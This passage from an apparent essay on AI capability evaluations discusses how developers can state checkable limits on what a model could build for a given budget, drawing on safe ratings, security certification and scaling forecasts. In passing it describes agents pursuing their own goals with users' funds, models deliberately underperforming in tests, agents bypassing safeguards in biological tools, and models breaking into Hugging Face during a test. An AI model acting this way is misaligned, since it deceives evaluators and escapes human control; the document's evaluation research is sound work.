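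Developers are already building interfaces that make this kind of cooperation easier. AISI examined more than 1,000 public interfaces that link AI systems to financial tools. Between December 2024 and July 2025, a growing share of the new ones let agents take actions such as trading or transferring assets, instead of only reading data. AISI counted public listings and didn't check whether the interfaces worked as described, so the trend doesn't measure how much money agents moved.

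If the agent later starts pursuing its own goal, it may keep the money and account access the user provided. An assessment of the system acting alone should then include these resources, even though the system could never have obtained them itself. For a widely used agent, the amount at risk is the total that all its users have entrusted to its copies. If a million users each gave their agent control of $100, the total would be $100 million, although the agents could pool that money only if they coordinated and nobody intervened.

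An employee of an AI laboratory who secretly directs 30 internal agents can combine the two budgets differently, because they have the laboratory's compute as well as a legal identity and somewhere to work. Calling this person a "user" would be misleading if an evaluator then allotted them $1,000 and a home computer.

An agent can also hire people, and their wages count against its budget. At $500 a day, $1,000 buys two days of work and $1 million buys 2,000 days, or about eight years of one person's working time. Hired people can provide the premises, physical skill and legal identity that an AI system lacks. They can also refuse, do the work badly or call the police. Anyone setting a budget that allows hiring should therefore specify which tasks people would knowingly do for the agent, and which they might do without understanding what the tasks are for.

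For a malicious user, the no-model baseline separates what the model adds from what the user could have hired people to do without it. The baseline works differently when an AI system acts on its own, because removing the model also removes the actor. If an AI agent pays a criminal to break into a hospital's computers, the criminal may do all the technical work, but without the agent nobody would have ordered the break-in.

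## Whether anyone can set an upper limit on what a model could build

A developer who knows whose budget matters still has to show that a model can't build a dangerous tool within that budget. But a test only shows what an agent built, and its failure to build the tool may be due to bad luck, a poor prompt or too little time.

Evaluators can try four ways of inferring an upper limit from failed attempts. They can use more resources than the attacker could, extrapolate from results with fewer resources, argue that every known method requires too many resources, or check whether a stronger builder also fails.

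### Proof and stated confidence

*What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (Barnett and Thiergart, 2024) argues that evaluations can show that a model has a capability but can't set an upper limit on what it can do. Its main reason is that nobody has a principled way to tell whether evaluators have got a model's best performance. On one cybersecurity test, GPT-4 Turbo at first exploited only 5 per cent of the instances of a common software flaw. With new scaffolding from the Naptime project, the same model exploited 71 per cent at the first attempt and all of them when it could try repeatedly. A model that has only some of the skills for a task might also learn the rest from material in its prompt.

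Barnett and Thiergart consider misuse easier to assess, because evaluators only have to find whatever attackers could find. Evaluators can also give themselves an advantage, such as by testing a version of the model without safety training. They think this advantage could be enough against amateurs but perhaps not against states, and it largely disappears if the model's parameters leak or the developer publishes them. An AI system acting on its own is harder to assess, since it might use abilities that evaluators never found, or deliberately do badly in tests.

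One reply is that engineers work with limits they can't prove. They can't show that a bridge will never break under any load, so they state the load it should carry, add a margin and aim for a very low chance of failure. A claim that a model can't build something could take the same form, such as "we are 95 per cent confident that fewer than one project in 100 would succeed at this budget".

The reply is sound, but bridge engineers can base their figures on tested materials and long records of failures. *We need a science of evals* warns that people can't yet trust evaluations as they would those in a mature field, partly because small changes to a prompt can alter the results. Cryptography may be a closer comparison. Nobody has proved that AES is secure, and confidence in it rests largely on more than two decades of failed attempts by motivated experts to break it. Few models get that much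 attention before release.

The confidence evaluators state must also account for the chance that the test's assumptions are wrong. If they are 95 per cent confident in a limit assuming attackers have no better scaffolding than they do, and that assumption has an 80 per cent chance of being true, they can justify only 76 per cent confidence overall (0.95 × 0.8).

### Spending more than the attacker

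Since a larger budget never removes a capability, a model's failure at $10,000 is evidence that it would also fail at $1,000.

Suppose evaluators run 29 separate projects at $10,000 each, and all of them fail. If the true chance of success were 10 per cent, this would happen less than 5 per cent of the time (0.9^29 ≈ 0.047). The evaluators can therefore be 95 per cent confident that the chance is below 10 per cent, at a cost of $290,000. To be equally confident that it is below 1 per cent, they would need 299 projects, all failures, at a cost of almost $3 million.

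The result is more informative about an attacker with $1,000. If a $10,000 project amounts to ten independent attempts at $1,000, and the agent can recognise a working tool, then 29 failed projects count as 290 failed attempts, which would put the attacker's chance of success below about 1 per cent. But the calculation is worthless if every project failed for the same reason, such as scaffolding that kept the agent from running a program it needed.

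The margin also has to cover whatever attackers do better than evaluators. Better scaffolding alone could use up most of a tenfold margin, since two weeks of scaffolding work cut the token use of the AI Security Institute's agent almost eightfold. More spending may not be able to replace some improvements. For example, nobody knows whether any budget would have taken GPT-4 Turbo from 5 to 71 per cent with its original scaffolding.

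Evaluators also run short of money and time. Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (2026) describes how rising compute costs and rapid development were squeezing them in July 2026, and some testers told Axios that they were getting far less time with new models. Evaluators cannot outspend a state that has $1 billion. Tests with generous budgets can also be dangerous, because they give an agent more resources to misuse. In July 2026, OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models, during a safety test. Outspending the attacker is therefore most practical for threats from individuals and small groups, and for tools that an agent can build in a closed environment.

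### Extrapolating from smaller budgets

If evaluators can't afford the attacker's budget, they can test at several smaller ones and extend the curve. The difficulty is that very different curves can fit the same results. In this invented example, evaluators have tested an agent at up to $10,000 per project and want to know how it would do with $1 million:

| Budget per project | Chance of success, curve A | Chance of success, curve B |
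|---|---|---|
| $100 | 1.0% | 0.9% |
| $1,000 | 2.9% | 3.2% |
| $10,000 | 8.3% | 7.4% |
| $100,000 | 21% | 11% |
| $1 million | 45% | 12% |

Both curves are S-shaped, but B levels off at 12 per cent while A keeps rising towards 100. The evaluators would need roughly 3,500 projects at $10,000, or $35 million, to tell 8.3 per cent from 7.4 with reasonable confidence. They could learn more from ten projects at $1 million each, which would cost $10 million.

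Even when a curve has clearly levelled off, a model might do better by using the same number of tokens differently. Longer runs hardly helped models on HealthBench, but when McFadyen and colleagues split the same total of 10 million tokens between ten shorter runs, the chance that at least one answer was good rose from 50 to 78 per cent. A user would still have to recognise the good answer. On FrontierMath, the same split added only about 3 percentage points. McFadyen and colleagues used one simple kind of scaffolding throughout and call their results a conservative lower bound.

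An old model's curve is also a poor guide to a new model's. On FrontierMath, Opus 4 and GPT-5 levelled off at budgets where most of their successors kept improving. On most of the benchmarks, the newer models did better mainly because they solved harder tasks and solved them more reliably. Needing fewer tokens contributed less consistently.

Extrapolation can work very well when little besides scale changes. *Meta Models* (2026) uses 88 training runs that all followed one recipe. Its forecasting method learned from 81 of them, none larger than 3 × 10^20 operations, and predicted the loss, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, of seven larger ones, the largest with 333 times as much computation. The forecasts were off by 0.0093 on average, and by 0.032 for the largest run. A standard scaling formula fitted to the same 81 runs was off by 0.149 on average, 16 times as much, so the choice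 of forecasting method mattered a lot even here. Attackers don't have to keep to one recipe, and they care about whether a tool works, which is harder to predict than loss.

Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities*, allowed the recipe to vary. They asked how good a model can get with a given amount of pretraining compute, whatever post-training people then apply. They combined about 5,000 existing results, mostly from a public leaderboard of open-weight models, with some 2,400 models they tested themselves. For each of six benchmarks they fitted a curve that 98 per cent of the models should not exceed:

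*q*(*z*) = *y*₀ + *L* / (1 + e^(−(*a* + *βz*)))

Here *z* is the base-10 logarithm of the pretraining compute, *y*₀ is the lowest score on the curve, *L* is how far the curve can rise, and *a* and *β* set where and how steeply it rises. With 10^24 operations, the attainable score comes to 83 per cent on a test of following instructions and 54 per cent on a set of hard mathematics problems.

To find out whether such a curve holds for later models, Zhang and colleagues divided the leaderboard into four periods ending in March 2025, fitted the curve to one period and checked it against the next. On four of the six benchmarks, the share of newer models below the curve was within two percentage points of the intended 98 per cent. Too many newer models exceeded the curve in mathematics and, to a lesser extent, in following instructions. The models they tested themselves, released up to March 2026,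 also mostly stayed below the old curves, with mathematics again the main exception.

A separate estimate based on model size shows that an upper limit set for small models from early results can be far too low. For a model with 13 billion parameters, the attainable score in mathematics rose from 3 per cent at the start of the period covered by the data to 94 per cent at the end. On a test that depends more on knowledge, it rose from 15 to 52 per cent.

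The four stable benchmarks give some support for extrapolation, but less than they may seem to. When Zhang and colleagues checked one period against the next, they used only amounts of compute that the earlier models had already covered, so they didn't test whether the curve holds for larger budgets. The curve is also meant to leave 2 per cent of models above it. That suits a company planning a training run, because the very best scores may come from luck or leaked test questions. For example, one modified version of a small Llama model scored 48 per cent in mathematics, when the next best version scored 8 per cent. But if 200 groups try to build a weapon, about four will do better than a limit drawn this way.

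### Arguing from what the task requires

Evaluators may not need to run the project if they know that it requires far more than the attacker has. Suppose the cheapest known way to build a tool costs $5 million, nearly all of it for training a model. An attacker with $100,000 has one-fiftieth of that amount.

This gap will shrink, since better algorithms let people reach the same performance with less computation. If the computation required falls by a factor of *g* each year, and nothing else changes, the gap closes after ln 50 / ln *g* years. Published estimates of *g* range from about 3 to about 60:

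| Yearly gain in efficiency | Time until $100,000 is enough | Present cost needed for the limit to last two years |
|---|---|---|
| Factor of 3 | 3.6 years | $900,000 |
| Factor of 6 | 2.2 years | $3.6 million |
| Factor of 60 | 1 year | $360 million |

A developer who wants the limit to last two years can rely on a $5 million requirement at either of the lower rates, but not at the highest. Cheaper hardware would shorten all these times. If the computing power a dollar buys also doubled every 18 months, as Lenstra and Verheul assumed, the 3.6 years would become 2.5.

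The estimates differ partly because they cover different kinds of progress. The factor of 3 comes from Ho and colleagues (2024), who studied the pretraining of language models from 2012 to 2023. Estimates for models released between 2023 and 2025 run from about 16 to 60 and also include gains from post-training. Many of the newer models reason at length before they answer, so part of their improvement comes from extra computation during use, which an estimate of training compute leaves out.

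The higher estimates also measure how quickly developers catch up with a level that somebody has already reached. These developers know that the level is possible, and can train their models on the outputs of existing ones. This rate is relevant to an attacker who wants to copy an existing tool, but it may be too high for a tool that nobody has built.

Finally, the higher estimates depend heavily on a few models. Researchers usually pick a benchmark score and track the smallest amount of training compute known to have reached it. In one set of results, the yearly gain ranged from a factor of 2 to about 30,000 depending on the score chosen, with a median of 16 and a weighted average of 57. Leaving out two models that used unusually large amounts of compute lowered the weighted average to 44. Newer models may also do better on a benchmark because their developers trained them for it or because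 its questions leaked, which would make progress look faster than it was.

The NanoGPT speedrun avoids some of these problems because contestants all train on the same hardware towards the same target. Their records improved by a factor of about 6.6 a year. But the speedrun covers a single small model that many people worked hard to speed up, and progress on an obscure tool might be much slower.

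An argument from requirements holds up longer when part of the cost isn't for computation. If $1 million of the $5 million pays for laboratory measurements the builder needs, better training algorithms can't bring the total below $1 million. The limit then fails only if somebody publishes the measurements, sells them cheaply or finds a way to do without them. Evaluators should therefore list each requirement separately and say how it might become cheaper.

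### Using a stronger builder as a stand-in

If a team of experts with good tools and plenty of money can't build something, a less capable builder will probably fail too. OpenAI used this reasoning in August 2025 when deciding whether to release its open-weight model gpt-oss. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) studied how dangerous an attacker could make the model by training it further. They assumed the attacker had technical expertise, relevant data and a GPU budget of perhaps several million dollars, but could not train a comparable model from scratch. OpenAI's researchers played the attacker, using the company's most effective training methods.

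The researchers first trained the model to stop refusing dangerous requests. They then trained it to be as capable as possible in biology, using a web browser, and in cybersecurity, using capture-the-flag exercises. They compared it with three other open-weight models and with o3, which OpenAI had judged to be below its "High" level of danger in both fields.

The retrained model generally did worse than o3. In biology, it scored one point higher than o3 on one of OpenAI's four main tests, lower on the other three, and about the same on outside tests. It answered written questions well but fell far short of human experts at finding mistakes in laboratory procedures, even after training aimed at that skill. Having several copies vote on an answer didn't help. Wallace and colleagues concluded that gpt-oss might add slightly to the biological capabilities of existing open models, but they may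 have overestimated how much it added because they hadn't retrained those other models. The results contributed to OpenAI's decision to release gpt-oss.

OpenAI says its Safety Advisory Group reviewed the experiments. METR also reviewed the methods, under a nondisclosure agreement that required OpenAI's approval for what METR published. METR (2025) made 17 recommendations, and OpenAI adopted nine. METR judged that OpenAI had fully carried out five of the six most urgent and partly addressed the other.

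The unfinished one concerned the limit itself. OpenAI told METR that it had set internal thresholds for biology and chemistry in advance, but it has not published clear criteria for a "High" rating, so outsiders can't tell how far below the threshold the retrained model was. METR also noted that o3 had already outperformed experts on three of four biology tests. The exception was the test of finding mistakes in laboratory procedures, so much depended on that test, and an early version of it had overstated models' abilities.

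Because OpenAI's staff had more skill and better methods than most attackers, their failure is stronger evidence than an ordinary failed test. But it applies only to attackers with fewer resources than OpenAI. METR's review left out, for example, the possibility that a biology company would retrain the model extensively for its own purposes and publish the result. An attacker who started from that model would need to do much less. OpenAI's methods will also become less exceptional as others improve theirs.

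Human experts may not be better builders than AI agents. In METR's study of the NanoGPT speedrun, agents made more progress than people at small budgets. An expert's failure to build something with $1,000 is therefore only weak evidence that an agent would fail with the same sum. Failure by a team of experts with far more money and the best available agents would be stronger evidence.

### Tools that help build better tools

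All four approaches are less reliable when an agent can first build something that makes the rest of the work cheaper. Suppose a dangerous tool costs $400,000 to build directly, and an attacker has $100,000. The agent can first build helper programs, each of which costs $10,000 and halves the cost of building the tool. With one helper the total is $210,000, with two it is $120,000, and with three it is $80,000, which the attacker can afford.

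If the evaluators' agent tries to build the dangerous tool directly, it will fail even with $300,000, three times the attacker's budget. Extrapolation won't reveal the danger either, because an agent that builds the helpers first produces no results to extrapolate from until it has spent nearly $80,000. An argument from requirements would reach the wrong conclusion if it used the $400,000 figure. Experts used as a stand-in might not think of building the helpers.

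Real helpers may save much less. In the speedrun study, Opus 4.8 achieved a speedup of 1.5 per cent. A helper that cut the cost of a $400,000 project by the same percentage would save $6,000, so it wouldn't be worth spending $10,000 on unless the builder could reuse it. But an agent that starts with poor tools has much more room for improvement than one that starts from a record set by experts.

More broadly, Barnett and Thiergart warn that if AI systems automate AI research, capabilities may grow faster than human evaluators can follow. They add that a system able to learn new capabilities on its own no longer has a fixed set of capabilities to measure.

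Evaluators can at least look for the effect by telling agents to build helper tools first, letting them keep these between projects, and recording whether each new tool takes fewer resources to build than the last. If the reductions soon shrink, a modest margin may be enough. If they don't, evaluators have little basis for setting a limit on what a model could build in more rounds than they tested.

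### Cheaper methods that nobody knows yet

If a known method costs $5 million, then $5 million is enough, but a cheaper method may exist. Ruling that out requires a proof, and such proofs are available for very few of the tasks that worry developers.

A model might find a cheaper method before any person does. Barnett and Thiergart give the example of a model that discovers a new type of security flaw. Evaluators can't train the model to reveal this ability, because they have no examples to train it on. Experts standing in for the model may fail because they lack the same idea. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that a new kind of training recipe could increase what people can achieve with a given amount of compute. Their method would detect the change only after enough people had used the recipe.

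The history of the speedrun is somewhat reassuring, because new records cut the training time by only about 4 per cent on average. When progress is this gradual and public, evaluators can see results approaching a claimed limit and withdraw the claim before it becomes false. But they can't see private work, and large jumps do happen, as Naptime's scaffolding shows.

Agents have so far done better at tasks that can be scored automatically than at open-ended research, so an unexpected shortcut is probably more likely in software than in laboratory biology.

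Evaluators can include the chance that someone finds a new method in their stated confidence. If they think there is a 5 per cent chance each year that someone finds a method within the attacker's resources, the chance that nobody does so within three years is about 86 per cent (0.95^3), however carefully they have estimated the resources the known method needs. The 5 per cent would be a judgement, since nobody has good data on how often such methods are found. Evaluators should publish it with the claim so that others can see how much the result depends on it.

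## How a threat model should state its resource limits

A developer who publishes a claim that a model can't do something needs to word it so that others can check it. People in other fields have long written checkable claims. The maker of a burglary safe, for example, claims only that it withstood skilled people with certain tools for a certain time.

### Minutes of work with named tools

Under ULSE's *Standard for Burglary-Resistant Safes* (2011), which US manufacturers use, the name of each class gives the terms of the test. A TL-15 safe has to withstand tools for 15 minutes. A TRTL-30 safe has to withstand tools and torches for 30 minutes, and a TXTL-60X6 safe has to withstand tools, torches and explosives for 60 minutes. The ending "X6" means that testers attack the body of the safe as well as the door.

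*A TL Rated Safe Guide*, from the manufacturer American Security Safes, describes the TL-15 test. Two skilled testers succeed if they open the door or make a hole of at least six square inches. Their tools can include drills up to half an inch thick. The clock runs only while they are using the tools, so pauses to rest or plan don't count. A buyer can therefore find out what counted as success, who attacked the safe, what tools they used and how long they worked.

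*Physical security controls for non-practitioners*, in the 2002 edition of the US Code of Federal Regulations, set four ratings for a safe holding the most tightly controlled drugs: 30 man-minutes against entry that leaves no trace, 10 man-minutes against force, 20 man-hours against manipulation of the lock, and 20 man-hours against radiological techniques. These units measure labour, so two people working for five minutes use up the 10 man-minutes.

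The computer scientist Matt Blaze thought that safe makers described their attackers far more carefully than computer security specialists did. But in *Safecracking for the computer scientist* (2004), he treats safe ratings as guidelines, useful mainly for comparing one safe with another, because the rated times are neither upper nor lower bounds on how long a break-in takes. Burglars rarely have the testers' favourable conditions, and may need an hour or more to force open a government container rated at zero minutes against force. But somebody may also invent a better tool after the test, which could make a break-in faster than the rating.

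A rating also covers only the kinds of attack that the testers tried. Most commercial safes have locks that resist only non-experts. An expert can often work out the combination from small irregularities in how the dial behaves, and open a safe that would take considerable effort to force. *Hacking Electronic Safes* (Schneier, 2025) quotes an account of two researchers, Omo and Rowley, who found an easier way to open safes with Securam Prologic electronic locks. They could misuse an unlocking method meant for locksmiths, without special hardware. A rating against drills and torches would not have measured resistance to this attack. Similarly, a model's failure to build one kind of attack tool is little evidence about whether it could build other kinds.

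### Points for time, skill and secrets

The Common Criteria are an international scheme for certifying the security of computer products. Under their *Common Methodology for Information Technology Security Evaluation* (2022), an evaluator tries to break into the product while playing an attacker whose "attack potential" is Basic, Enhanced-Basic, Moderate or High. The evaluator searches for publicly known weaknesses and, in more demanding evaluations, also analyses the evidence submitted about the product.

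EURO-MILS's *Addendum to CEM* lists five factors that make up attack potential: elapsed time, expertise, knowledge of the product, window of opportunity and equipment. Evaluators assign points to an attack based on what it requires under each factor. GlobalPlatform (2026), an industry body for secure devices, summarises the point ranges in the general method. Time runs from 1 point for less than a week to 19 for more than six months, expertise from 0 for a layman to 8 for multiple experts, and knowledge from 0 for public information to 11 for critical secrets.

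Suppose one attack would take a layman with public information more than six months. It scores 19 points for time and none for expertise or knowledge. Another attack takes less than a week but requires multiple experts and critical secrets, so it scores 1 + 8 + 11 = 20. If the other two factors are equal, the totals differ by only one point, although the first attack needs an amateur with enough time and the second needs a team of experts with inside information. Anyone using the result needs to see the separate scores, just as they need the quantities behind a total in dollars.

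Smartcard evaluators also separate the work of finding an attack from the work of repeating it, which corresponds closely to the difference between building a tool and running it. Under the Joint Interpretation Library's *Application of Attack Potential to Smartcards and Similar Devices* (2020), they score each phase and add the scores. But the total can hide which phase is difficult. Suppose one attack scores 18 for finding and 2 for repeating, and another scores 2 and 18. Both total 20, but if someone publishes a script for the first, anyone can repeat it at a difficulty of 2 points, while the second remains difficult to repeat. A claim about tools built by AI should therefore state the resources needed to build a tool separately from those needed to run it.

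GlobalPlatform notes that attacks with several parts are "not really considered" in this approach, and calls the scaling of attacks catastrophic. Both problems apply to agents, which can build one tool to help build another and then run many copies of the result.

In Swedish IT security certification, evaluators don't have to test attacks that require more than the stated attack potential. They should repeat their search of public vulnerability databases if 30 days or more pass between that search and the final version of the technical report, according to the Swedish Certification Body for IT Security's *Scheme Note 22* (2022).

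A threat model should also state the evaluators' own resources. iTeh Standards' *Fixed-time cybersecurity evaluation methodology for ICT products* (2022) summarises a European standard that defines evaluators' skill levels and estimates the work each task needs, so that an evaluation can fit into a fixed time. Readers can use this information to judge how thorough the evaluation was.

### Levels of attacker

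In *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), RAND matched five levels of security to five levels of attacker who might try to steal a model's parameters:

| Level | Attackers |
|---|---|
| 1 | Amateurs, and more experienced hackers who attack at random |
| 2 | Many professional hackers working alone, and capable groups in low-priority attacks |
| 3 | Crime syndicates, well-resourced terrorist organisations, industrial spies and disgruntled employees |
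| 4 | Leading state-backed groups, in operations they can carry out more than 100 times a year |
| 5 | The most capable states, in their top-priority operations |

Level 5 allows for roughly 1,000 people with expertise years ahead of public knowledge, working for years with up to $1 billion. A state may belong to level 4 or level 5, depending on how much it wants a particular model, so naming the actor isn't enough to specify the budget.

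RAND's Level 3 groups employees with crime syndicates because defending against them takes similar investment, although the necessary measures only partly overlap. This grouping is useful to a company deciding how much to spend on security, but less useful for a claim about what someone could build. An employee with a login but little money may be able to build different tools than a syndicate with money but no login.

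RAND also states that the second security level doesn't cover insiders, although they are one of the biggest risks for a system at that level. Similarly, if evaluators base an inability claim only on tests of what outsiders could build, they should say that the claim doesn't cover employees.

RAND's attackers want to steal a model rather than build something with it, but theft matters here because evaluators lose much of their advantage over attackers if somebody steals the parameters. In 2024, Barnett and Thiergart cited experts who believed that determined states could already do so. A claim about a model that runs only on the developer's servers should therefore name the strongest attacker the developer expects to keep out, and it can use RAND's levels to do this.

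Ideas can leak as well. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* applies the five levels to research methods and identifies 44 ways of attacking them. Some insights can leak through a brief conversation or a glimpse of a screen. A leaked method that makes training cheaper lowers the cost of building a tool, even if no model leaks.

### What developers test and what they are asked to add

According to Righetti and colleagues, most leading developers test whether their models provide dangerous biological information or help people operate biological AI tools. But developers don't appear to study systematically whether their models help people modify such tools or build new ones. Righetti and colleagues propose that developers privately test whether their models help people use, modify and create these tools.

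Righetti and colleagues would extend safeguards in the same way. They want filters to detect risky modifications of biological models, and suggest that developers might offer help with such modifications only to approved users. During Lukosiute's weekend project, Claude Code neither refused a request nor asked what the work was for. A filter that screens for dangerous biology questions may not flag someone preparing data and adjusting a training program.

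The Frontier Model Forum wants evaluators to test whether agents can reproduce restricted tools from published papers and other open information, and whether they can restore abilities that a tool's developer deliberately removed. The AI Security Institute's test of rebuilding biological tools from papers covers the first.

The Forum cites experiments suggesting that agents may ignore, bypass or disable safeguards inside biological tools. Evaluators should therefore check that such a safeguard works before assuming that it keeps an agent from using a function.

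These proposals cover what a model could build, but they don't set a budget for building it. The Forum distinguishes non-experts, experts and agents outside human control, but it doesn't specify how much money or time each has. Righetti and colleagues report what one project cost, which is useful for choosing a limit.

CSIS lists six things to measure:

- the harmful outcome and the threshold for it
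- the actor and what that actor already has
- the obstacle the model removes
- the change in speed, scale, reliability, concealment or required expertise
- the human work and physical constraints that remain
- any benefit to defenders

The list covers actors well and includes concealment, which other lists often omit. An attacker who has to stay unnoticed, like someone opening a safe without leaving a trace instead of forcing it, can't use every resource they could pay for. But the list doesn't include a spending limit or a date. CSIS also wants the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation to develop test protocols for particular actors with other agencies, and those protocols could specify both.

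Developers' own thresholds also specify some limits and omit others. OpenAI's "High" threshold for biological and chemical weapons names an actor, the novice, and a baseline, the tools available in 2021. But it doesn't give a budget, and a novice with $50,000 is a different threat from one with $500. The phrase "with the right tools and access", from OpenAI's account of its critical cyber rating, is even less specific. Goemans and colleagues' template is more specific because it states how much money and time its attackers have.

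Some company policies also include a safety margin. Barnett and Thiergart found that the first version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy and Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework explicitly relied on a gap between the first warning signs in tests and real danger, while OpenAI's framework and a later version of Anthropic's did so implicitly. They considered this assumption poorly supported, because a dangerous ability might appear at the same time as its warning sign. Stating the margin in resources, such as "the test allowed ten times the attacker's budget", at least lets readers know what the evaluators did.

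### What a complete claim contains

No published document seems to contain all the items that a claim about constructive capability needs, but most have a precedent in the fields above. A complete claim would state:

1. the task, a test that settles whether someone has done it, and the chance of success
2. the actor, with their skills and starting position, and whether the resources belong to a user or to the AI system itself
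3. a limit for each resource: money at dated prices, time, labour, and any equipment, data or access that money can't buy
4. the free resources, with a date and the names of the strongest models and tools
5. the build cost and the run cost, stated separately
6. the resources the evaluators used, and the margin between these and the actor's limits
7. an expiry date, and the events that would reopen the claim earlier

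Readers need the second and third items together. They can infer little from a $1,000 limit without knowing whether an experienced engineer or a beginner is spending it, or from the person's skill level without knowing the limit.

The seventh item needs both a date and a list of events. With only a date, a claim would stay in force for months after somebody published a method that needs fewer resources. The date is still necessary because people may miss an event, or many small improvements may add up without any of them seeming important. CSIS similarly recommends that government agencies buying AI systems require recurring evaluations, as well as a new assessment after a material change in a model's performance.

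### A chess engine, written out in full

In this invented example, evaluators want to say that Model M can't build a strong chess engine. The complete claim might read as follows:

| Part of the claim | Wording |
|---|---|
| Task | Build a chess engine rated 2400 or more over 400 games against a published panel of opponents, with ten minutes per player |
| Chance of success | Below 5 per cent per project, stated with 95 per cent confidence |
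| Actor | One hobbyist who can program but has never written a chess engine, using their own resources |
| Limits on building | $200 at the prices of 1 October 2026, 14 days, 20 hours of the hobbyist's time, and one home computer without a graphics card |
| Access | Model M through its public service, and the internet, but no help from other people |
| Free resources on 1 October 2026 | Open-weight models, compilers and articles on chess programming. Existing engines may serve as opponents, but the new engine may not contain their code, formulas or trained networks |
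| Limits on running | One processor core and one gigabyte of memory |
| Evidence and margin | 59 projects at five times the limits on money, time and labour, all unsuccessful. The best engine reached 2210 |
| Expiry | 1 April 2027 |
| Events that reopen the claim | A new version of Model M, the publication of a much better method or prompt for building engines, or an engine rated 2300 from any project within the limits |

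The stated confidence comes from the 59 failures. If each project had a 5 per cent chance of success, all 59 would fail only about 4.8 per cent of the time (0.95^59). The test's larger budgets add a margin of safety, provided that its participants were at least as skilled as the hobbyist and the projects didn't all fail for the same avoidable reason.

The bare sentence "Model M cannot build a strong chess engine" leaves out nearly all of this. Suppose a professional programmer spends $5,000 and uses Model M to build an engine rated 2500. The sentence now looks false, and critics may conclude that the evaluators were incompetent. The full claim is unaffected, because it never covered professionals with $5,000.

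Suppose a hobbyist with $150 builds an engine rated 2320. Someone defending the bare sentence could reply that 2320 isn't really strong. Under the full claim, the evaluators have to look again, because they said in advance that a rating of 2300 would be a reason to.

Other people can also prove the full claim wrong. If another laboratory ran ten projects within the limits and three succeeded, the result would be hard to reconcile with a 5 per cent chance of success per project. At that rate, three or more of the ten would succeed only about 1.2 per cent of the time. One success in ten would be much weaker evidence against the claim, since exactly one project would succeed about a third of the time.

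The claim covers only what a hobbyist can build, not what they can obtain, because of the rule against reusing existing engines. For a dangerous tool, evaluators couldn't exclude published code, because an attacker would use that code.

The actor's skill and hardware matter just as much. Hogarth's engine Sable is far stronger than 2400, but he had a graphics card and made the design decisions himself. A claim that covers only beginners without graphics cards could be true of the same model, but it would give no reassurance about people like him.

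Such a claim is expensive to support. The 59 projects would cost $59,000 and take 5,900 hours of the participants' time. At $500 for an eight-hour day, that time would cost about another $369,000. Evaluators could replace most of the participants with a fixed set of instructions, but the claim would then assume that the instructions are as useful as a real person's help, and the evaluators would have to state that assumption.

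### Choosing limits that the model will fail

A developer can set any of these limits, not just the sum of money, so that the model fails. For example, if Model M succeeds on a computer with a graphics card, the developer can specify a computer without one. This trick is harder to notice when the claim is more precise.

A safe manufacturer can choose to apply for a TL-15 rating instead of a TL-30, but it doesn't write the rating classes, so it can't invent one that excludes drills. AI evaluators could similarly use a few standard attackers whose budgets an outside body sets and updates. The developer would report a result for every attacker.

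Standard classes also have drawbacks. RAND observes that an overly prescriptive framework can distract an organisation from its specific needs, while an overly flexible one can leave organisations that follow it insecure. One compromise is to require developers to cover the standard attackers and let them add others that suit their model.

A fixed standard can also measure the wrong thing. In Blaze's example, the most common class of commercial combination lock had to offer at least a million combinations. But such a lock may accept a number slightly to either side of the right one, and many locks restrict the last number, so as few as 51,200 combinations may be distinct. Following one manufacturer's advice on choosing a "good" combination would reduce these to 22,330, less than 2.5 per cent of the advertised million. A robotic dialler can search most three-number locks overnight or over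 a weekend. A limit of "100 million tokens" could mislead in the same way, without anyone cheating, if a new model does far more with each token, so an outside body would have to check now and then that the limit's units still reflect how hard the task is.

### Telling attackers what they need

A detailed claim may also help the attackers it describes. If evaluators announce that a tool is out of reach at $1,000 but that one project succeeded at $4,000, attackers learn roughly how much money they need. A list of events that would require reassessing the claim could be worse, because attackers may learn from it the one dataset or method they still lack.

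The safe trade has long dealt with this risk through secrecy. Blaze describes a treatise on opening combination locks whose readers were advised to destroy it once they had learned its techniques. Secrecy makes it difficult for buyers to judge a safe for themselves, so they rely mostly on the industry. It can also leave them exposed. Schneier reports that Omo and Rowley told Securam about their techniques in the spring of 2024 but did not make them public until 2025 because of legal threats. During that time, owners had no warning that their locks were vulnerable.

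Developers can publish the actor, the limits, the number of projects and the expiry date, which reveal little about how to build a tool. An outside auditor can examine the more revealing details in confidence, including the prompts, the failed attempts that came closest to working and the missing ingredients. CSIS recommends disclosing enough about methods and limitations for an audit without publishing instructions for misuse. If a result reveals a weakness that someone can fix, delaying publication may help. Righetti and colleagues sent a draft of their study to AI companies, government institutes and biosecurity experts, and offered to delay publication for up to 90 days.

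Some risk remains, because attackers can learn where not to waste their money even from a budget at which every attempt failed. For most threats, the benefit to attackers is small compared with what regulators and customers gain. For the few where it may not be, the public version should contain only the actor, the conclusion and the name of the auditor who saw the rest.

### Numbers that look more certain than they are

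Only part of "$1,000, 14 days, below 5 per cent" is the result of a measurement. The evaluators can count their failed projects but not how much money attackers have, and for states they may have little evidence. Barnett and Thiergart note that information about the most a state could do is classified, and that public sources allow only limited inferences.

Assuming that all attackers have the same budget can cause a large error. Suppose evaluators assume that an attacker has $1,000, but only half of attackers have that amount, while 30 per cent have $5,000 and 20 per cent have $20,000. If these budgets give success rates of 2, 10 and 25 per cent, the average chance of success is 9 per cent (0.5 × 2 + 0.3 × 10 + 0.2 × 25), more than four times the 2 per cent that the evaluators would report.

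Leaving out the numbers wouldn't remove this error, because the claim would still depend on an assumption about what attackers can spend, and readers couldn't see or correct it. Evaluators can reduce the false impression of certainty by saying which figures they measured, which they took from other sources and which they guessed. They can also report results for several budgets, so that a reader who thinks the attacker is richer can find the result that applies.

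When evaluators have no good basis for estimating an attacker's resource limits, they should leave that attacker out of the claim and say so. A developer might then claim that amateurs and small criminal groups couldn't build a certain tool with its model, while making no such claim about states. To argue that the model is also safe from misuse by states, the developer would need other evidence, such as evidence that states can't steal the parameters or get past the safeguards.
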